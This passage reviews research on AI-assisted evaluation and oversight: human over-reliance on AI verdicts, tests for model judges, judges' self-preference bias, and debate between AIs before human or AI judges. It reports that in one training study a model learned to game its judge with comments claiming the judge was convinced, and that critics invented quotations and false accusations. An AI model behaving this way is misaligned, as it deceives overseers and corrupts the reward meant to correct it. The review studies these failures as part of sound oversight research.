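Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the 280 hard sentences, even though it was less accurate on them than people. Nine groups of raters saw different parts of its output, and a tenth saw none of it. The table gives the average accuracy of individual raters in three of the groups. The 45% is calculated from the other figures.

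| Shown to raters | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong | All hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The third group shows over-reliance, which means trusting an AI's output when it doesn't deserve it. Jain and colleagues measured it by how much less accurate people were than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right but much worse than unaided raters when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably improve. Showing the verdict with a confidence score but no evidence also caused over-reliance. With the verdict alone, the loss of accuracy was smaller and could have been due to chance.

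Raters' accuracy on the hard sentences rose reliably only when they saw both the search results and the quotations. The search results alone made no clear difference, so the AI seems to have helped by selecting the relevant passages. Quotations can be useful even when the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from them, and raters who are not shown the AI's conclusion have to reach their own. Showing raters the AI's arguments for both verdicts, a simple form of debate, did not cause over-reliance, but it did not help either.

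Raters relied too much on the AI's reasoning and verdicts even though the researchers had warned them in several places that its output could mislead them. In a further test, the researchers offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for reaching 80% accuracy. This did not significantly raise overall accuracy, and raters who saw the reasoning and verdicts still relied on them too much.

Jain and colleagues next collected more ratings from people who were shown the search results and quotations, and took the majority verdict on each hard sentence. Combining these with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences raised accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%. Some of this rise may be due to practice, because earlier participants could return for this round.

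A final round of experiments supports that suspicion. By then, raters had more experience with the task and scored 74.1% on the hard sentences without help. The quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and raters who saw the AI's full output, including its confidence, scored only 70.0%. Dividing the work still helped, and overall accuracy with unaided raters was 90.3%. The gain from dividing the work is therefore more dependable than the gain from assistance, and developers would need to retest any form of assistance as their raters improve.

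The AI rater in this study came from a model that is now old. People would probably do better than a stronger rater on fewer sentences. The experiment would also be harder to run, because the researchers would need gold labels from people who could still outperform the rater.

### When a model can replace human raters

Many developers and researchers use a model judge instead of human raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test of whether this is justified. The test requires at least three people and the model to label the same 50 to 100 examples.

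The test leaves out each person in turn and compares how well that person and the model match the remaining people, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. The model passes if it does at least as well as the person left out in at least half of these comparisons. Suppose the model and two people call a comment hateful, and a third person disagrees. When the test leaves out the third person, the model matches both of the others and the third person matches neither, so this comment counts in the model's favour.

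Calderon and colleagues tried 24 combinations of six models and four prompting techniques on each of ten datasets. At least one combination passed on nine of the datasets. This is a generous way to count, because only one of the 24 had to pass. But the models included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, and newer ones would probably do better.

Passing the test shows that a model judge can stand in for the human raters in it, but not that the model or the raters are right. If the raters share a systematic error, a model that makes the same error will agree with them more than one that avoids it. For factual questions, developers should therefore also compare the model's judgments with gold labels. The comparison with human raters also does not show how a model judges answers it wrote itself.

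### Judges that favour their own answers

A model judge may prefer its own answers to those of other models. This bias is hard to measure because the judge's own answers may be better. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations by comparing answers of equal quality.

They had 20 models answer the same 100 requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer out of 10, and the researchers treated two answers to a request as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equal one from another model. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and counted a preference only if the model chose the same answer both times. They defined

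self-preference = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which it picks a preselected answer when both come from other models

LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the preselected answer in 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own answer in 19.3% of pairs and the preselected answer in 42.2%, a self-preference of −22.9 points. In all, eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of other models, and three showed no clear bias.

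More capable judges were not reliably fairer. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked the better answer in 87% of pairs with a large difference in quality, more than any other model in the study, but it also had the strongest self-preference.

The results depend on two other models' judgments of what counts as equal. Yang and colleagues checked these judgments with three human experts, whose groupings matched the models' on 79.8% of the pairs in a deliberately difficult sample. Their subtraction also cannot fully separate self-preference from a general preference for a style. A model that favors bulleted lists will probably write them, and may then choose its own answer because of the bullets. The leaderboard would be just as unfair to other models, but hiding which model wrote each answer would not help.

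Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, give another reason for caution about such measurements. A model that has answered a question badly may also be unable to tell which of two answers is better, and may choose its own by guessing. They therefore replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model and measured how much less often the judge chose the replacement.

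In one test, a small Qwen model gave its own inferior answers an average 37.6% chance of being the better one, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. When Roytburg and colleagues made the same comparison for four earlier studies, only about half of the reported cases of self-preference, a model's bias toward its own answers, remained statistically significant.

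*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge it tested, meaning that each tended to rank its own answers higher than other judges ranked them. Whether judges could see which model wrote each answer changed the size of the bias by only about 8%. Judges also favoured answers from other models in their own family about as much as their own. The finding that every judge showed self-preference conflicts with Yang and colleagues' finding that many models favour others' answers, but the two studies used different tasks and measures.

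The family effect may distort HealthBench scores, because GPT-4.1 grades other OpenAI models. Using physicians' criteria may not prevent this, since *The Judge Is Not Impartial* cites earlier work that found self-preference even when the criteria were fully objective. A safer check is to repeat the grading with judges from several companies and see whether the ranking changes.

Yang and colleagues reduced self-preference bias by having judges choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and then taking the majority of the five choices. Self-preference fell by an average of 31.5% in the four models they tested, but much of it remained. Even a fair judge may overlook corrections prompted by users, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues found.

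### Judgements of social bias that still need people

None of these studies tested model judges on social bias, so the case for replacing human raters is weaker for bias than for factual accuracy. A program can detect that a model treats two groups differently, but people still have to decide whether the difference is justified.

If a model describes equally qualified applicants differently, someone has to decide whether the wording disadvantages one group. Asking a model to compare the two versions is risky, because the models Kondapally and colleagues tested generally showed more dialect bias when they saw both dialects side by side.

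Developers also need people from the affected groups to judge whether an answer demeans them or leaves out something important. Even the strongest model judges in *JuICE* missed most of these omissions.

The basic form of the alternative annotator test is a poor guide here. In the example of the hateful comment, the lone dissenter's rating counts against human raters even if that person is the only rater from the group in question. Calderon and colleagues propose a modified version for subjective tasks that accounts for minority opinions.

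Jain and colleagues argue more broadly for continuing to ask people what they want, because people are by definition more accurate about this than any AI, and what they want changes over time. A model may learn to predict which descriptions of disabled people readers found insulting last year, but a developer can find out that the prediction is out of date only by asking readers again.

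## Experiments in which two AIs debate before a human judge

The raters in Jain and colleagues' study gained nothing from reading an AI's arguments for both verdicts, but neither side responded to the other. In a debate, each side can respond by pointing out the other's errors, which in theory should make it easier for a judge to find the truth. Researchers test this on questions with known answers.

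These experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong, and the judge can question the AI. Consultancy resembles everyday use of AI. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes, a person overseeing a deployed model is often deciding whether to accept that one model's answer.

Consultancy is easy to beat, however, because researchers typically make the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. If the AI chose its own answer and was right 80% of the time, the same judge would score 80%. A debate that beats consultancy may therefore still do worse than accepting a good model's answer, which is the baseline that Recchia and colleagues recommend.

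### Debates about a story

In the earliest of these experiments, people wrote the arguments. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories of about 5,000 words. The writers supported each argument with short quotations. Then 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers. They did better with the quotations than with the story alone, but adding the arguments did not clearly help them further.

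The arguments in that experiment did not respond to each other, so the team added a round of counter-arguments in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). They also picked the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32 and gave them five minutes per question. Judges who saw only the story and quotations were right 74.8% of the time, and those who also read the arguments and counter-arguments were right 72.2%. The difference could be due to chance, but there was no sign that the arguments helped.

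In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) hid the story from the judges, who had to rely on the debaters' quotations from it. The debaters were again people. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. Many errors in consultancies arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence, which is harder to do when an opponent can quote it.

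In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with language models and kept the story hidden from the judges. Human judges reached 88% accuracy with debate and 60% without it, while AI judges reached 76% and 48%, according to the project page, *debate simulation*. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy, but making a lone consultant more persuasive reduced it, according to the same page.

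A judge who cannot read the story will benefit from anyone who quotes the right passage, so these gains may come more from access to evidence than from the debate itself. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, therefore added tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, in which no text was hidden and the judge was a weaker model than the debaters. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate on these tasks helped little compared with letting the judge answer directly. Debate could reduce accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

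The experiments also differed in debate length and in who argued and who judged, so the hidden text may not explain the whole pattern.

### Ten unfamiliar scientific topics

Carro and colleagues returned to human judges for the largest recent experiment, published at the conference NeurIPS in 2026. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as mirror molecules and printed human organs. One pair consisted of the claim that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and the claim that it paid for exploratory research and then gave up on the idea.

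The researchers recruited people online, told them not to look anything up, and kept the results of 507. Each person first chose the statement they believed and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Most then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate about supersonic flight, one copy cited Concorde's commercial service, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

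Recording judges' beliefs before a debate matters because a judge who is right afterward may have already known the answer. It also shows how often a debate leads judges to abandon a correct belief.

| What people did | Sample | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one AI defending one statement | 80 people | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 people | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 people | 50.6% | 58.4% |
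| Read a debate, then a majority vote of three | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Of the 92 people who read a debate, 19 switched from the false statement to the true one and 4 switched the other way. In the consultancies, 16 of the 80 people switched to the true statement and 18 to the false one. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, more than debate did, but did not improve their accuracy.

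The final accuracy of 57.6% (53 of 92 people) is low for a choice between two statements. Random guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The rise looks large partly because this group started well below 50%.

Two more groups read debates in the same way before going on to a discussion, so including them gives a better estimate. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% among the 127 people in one group and from 50.5% to 54.3% among the 105 in the other. Across all three groups, 157 of 324 people (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) were right after it. This gain of 10 percentage points is too large to be chance, but it is smaller than the 16 points in the first group, and about two in five people still believed the false statement after the debate.

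The evidence that debate helped is also stronger than the evidence that it beat consultancy. Only 80 people took part in the consultancies, and they started 10 points higher than the 92 people in the main debate group.

Carro and colleagues also argue that the benefit carries over to related questions. For example, people who had read about the 1970s ban answered a question about a supersonic aircraft accident in 2000. Accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% on the new question, but the latter was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction for the number of tests). They base their argument on the similarity between this 58.4% and the 57.6% accuracy on the original questions. With groups this small, the true difference between the two could be more than 10 points in either direction.

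Debate may improve people's accuracy less when they already hold strong views. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested it on contested claims about COVID-19 and climate change in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. According to Carro and colleagues, accuracy improved less there than in their own experiment, for which they had deliberately chosen topics on which most people hold weak beliefs. However, Carro's participants also started with lower accuracy, so they had more room to improve.

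### Groups of judges

Carro and colleagues formed the voting groups in the table afterwards by combining the answers of three people who had read the same debate but never met as a group. The result is about what the jury theorem predicts. If each judge is independently right 58.6% of the time, a majority of three will be right 63% of the time, and these groups were right 62.5% of the time. Voting therefore seems to have added to the accuracy that judges had already gained from the debates.

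Weighting the votes by confidence raised accuracy slightly, to 65.3%, which is only two more correct decisions across the 72 groups than the simple majority made. But among people at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of everyone in the sample used for this analysis. A developer who kept only the confident judgements would have to discard most of the data, and about a quarter of the remaining judgements would be wrong.

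Real discussion did not help. When people talked in small groups for 3 to 10 minutes after the debate, their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. People who discussed the question with two AI models went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with AI judges, and the results varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy after reading debates. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that drop could be due to chance. The small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, which would explain why they started so far ahead of the human judges and why debate had little to add.

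To study mistaken judges, the researchers also told models to start with a true or false general belief about the topic. With these beliefs, majority votes by three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 did not significantly improve accuracy. When three copies discussed a debate, those in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (25.8%) than a wrong one (17.7%). Discussion improved accuracy only in panels of seven judges with different models and personas, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The gain may come from either the different models or the different personas, and it fits the theoretical point that a jury needs members who make different mistakes.

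### When a critic helps the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for a condition that would explain the mixed results. They used AI judges, and the tasks were coding problems and puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2, which a program can check. One copy of a stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. A second copy, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its view. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer.

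The critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger model with a weaker judge. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic had written. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism without testing it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The helpful pairings also involved the most capable models, so general ability might explain the difference.

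In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the experiment, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal describe a success and a failure. In the success, the task was to build a tree, a branching network of n points, whose branch sizes add up to a given total s. The proposer's program rejected some impossible totals but missed others, and the judge approved it after trying the sample cases. The critic pointed out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1. With three points the minimum is 5, but the program accepted a total of 3. The judge worked through this case and changed its verdict.

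In the failure, the critic correctly reported that a program gave the wrong result when n was 0. The judge dismissed this objection with high confidence, wrongly replying that the program treated 0 as a special case.

The size of the gain depends partly on the researchers' choice of metric, macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right and wrong solutions. One commenter on *When does debate help a weak judge?* objected that this kind of metric can give one set of random guesses a higher score than another. If half of all solutions are right, a judge who approves 50% of them at random gets a macro-F1 of 0.50, while one who approves 90% at random gets about 0.40. A critic could therefore raise the score by about 10 points just by making the judge less willing to approve.

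Harsher judging does not seem to be the whole explanation, because on its own it would also have led judges to reject more correct solutions. In the three successful pairings, the false approval rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the rate at which judges rejected correct solutions stayed about the same.

The commenter also objected that this was not really debate, because the critic could agree with the proposer. The format is closer to the critiques that helped people find faults in summaries and code. The verdicts were as good after a single critique as after the full back-and-forth that distinguishes debate.

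### Training a model through debate

Developers want better verdicts mainly so they can train models on them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind by training a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, acted as the judge and provided the reward without seeing the correct answers. The researchers used those answers only to measure the effect of the training.

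When the judge saw only the solutions, the model learned to exploit the judge. Accuracy improved early in training and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model began to insert comments that imitated the judge, such as a remark that the judge was convinced. Within the first 30% of training, the share of its solutions containing such comments reached about 90%.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic who argued that the solution was wrong. If the judge's votes gave the solution a reward of r, the critic received 1 − r. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained directly on the answer key. Debate thus recovered

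(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

or 45% of the gap. The two extra percentage points matter less than the fact that accuracy then stayed near its peak. On a task without an answer key, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that needs someone to stop training at the right moment is of little use.

The result depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early trials without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because length swayed the judge. Even with the limit, critics facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply improved the weakened judge's verdicts. Rebuttals can therefore be useful in training, even though Elasky and colleagues saw no benefit from them in single verdicts.

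Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect critics to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They report that Wells and colleagues also saw accuracy rise in debate training while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Both teams used models as judges. People may resist some of these tricks, but assertive wording seems to have misled crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues.

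### Whether persuasive skill favours the true side

Debate relies on the premise that a lie is harder to defend than to expose. That premise matters more as AI becomes more persuasive. Carro and colleagues cite research showing that larger, more capable Claude models are more persuasive than smaller ones.

If the truth is easier to defend, debates between equally skilled opponents should make it clearer as the debaters improve. Khan and colleagues' results support this, as do the changes of mind in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Across the three groups that read debates, 35% of the people who started out wrong switched to the true statement, compared with 16% of those who started out right and switched to the false one.

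On a pessimistic reading, an AI that is good at persuading people may be just as good at defending a false claim as a true one. Suppose a judge picks each side with probability proportional to its persuasive strength. If the true side has a strength of 3 and the false side 2, the judge is right 60% of the time, and doubling both strengths doesn't change that. More skill makes the judge more accurate only if it strengthens the true side proportionally more, and it makes the judge less accurate if the false side gains more.

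Present models may also be poor liars for reasons that will not last. Carro and colleagues had to make each debater keep to its assigned position, because developers train these models to be truthful and the two sides might otherwise have come to agree. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), found the effect described in its title. This effect favours the truth when the model's beliefs are correct, but a debater that believes something false could defend it just as well as its opponent defends the truth.

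The pessimistic reading is more convincing when a person is alone with a single AI and nobody corrects its false arguments. In the debates tested so far, the side arguing for the true answer has usually had some advantage. Nobody has shown that this advantage lasts when a developer intensively trains debaters to persuade human judges, and the critics in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' experiment are a reason to doubt that it does.

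### From two options to open-ended work

In most of the experiments with human judges, the judge knew that one of two answers was right, so discrediting one was enough to establish the other. But if two AIs propose different treatment plans or drafts of a report, both may be bad, and a debater can win by exposing its rival's faults while its own go unmentioned.

The researchers also chose the false answers and assigned each side a position to defend. A model doing open-ended work chooses its own claims, and could favour ones its judge is bad at checking. Carro and colleagues accept that using fixed statements measures how judges do on average, not how they would do on the worst claim a debater could find.

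Their questions also needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning, and a single fact, such as Concorde's years in service, could settle one. The weakness of a long report may instead be a missing comparison or a poor choice of method, and two experts can disagree about whether either is a fault. The theoretical protocols split long arguments up under strict rules, but debaters in these experiments mostly argued as they liked, so the proofs do not apply to these experiments. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines this looser format.

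One experiment on open-ended work had a discouraging result for debate. *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?* (Havranek and Irsova, 2026) tested AI feedback on 44 economics meta-analyses (studies that combine the results of earlier ones). Each paper's authors ranked three AI reports on it by usefulness. A leading model had written one report in a single pass. The other two came from tools in which several AI agents debated the paper, which Havranek and Irsova had built and expected to win. On average, the single-pass report ranked 0.66 and 0.57 places above the other two, although one of the debating tools had used about thirty times as much text.

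This was a different kind of debate, because the agents argued among themselves to improve a report and no judge chose between two sides. The papers' authors rated how useful the reports were, so a report they disliked may still have been right about their mistakes. But few people are better placed to judge comments on a paper than those who wrote it, and the extra argument did not produce comments they valued more.

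None of these experiments tested whether debate helps people recognise social bias. Carro and colleagues left out questions without a verifiable answer, because a change in people's beliefs about such questions would not show that their judgement had improved. They plan to study these questions separately, using measures of bias and fairness instead of accuracy.
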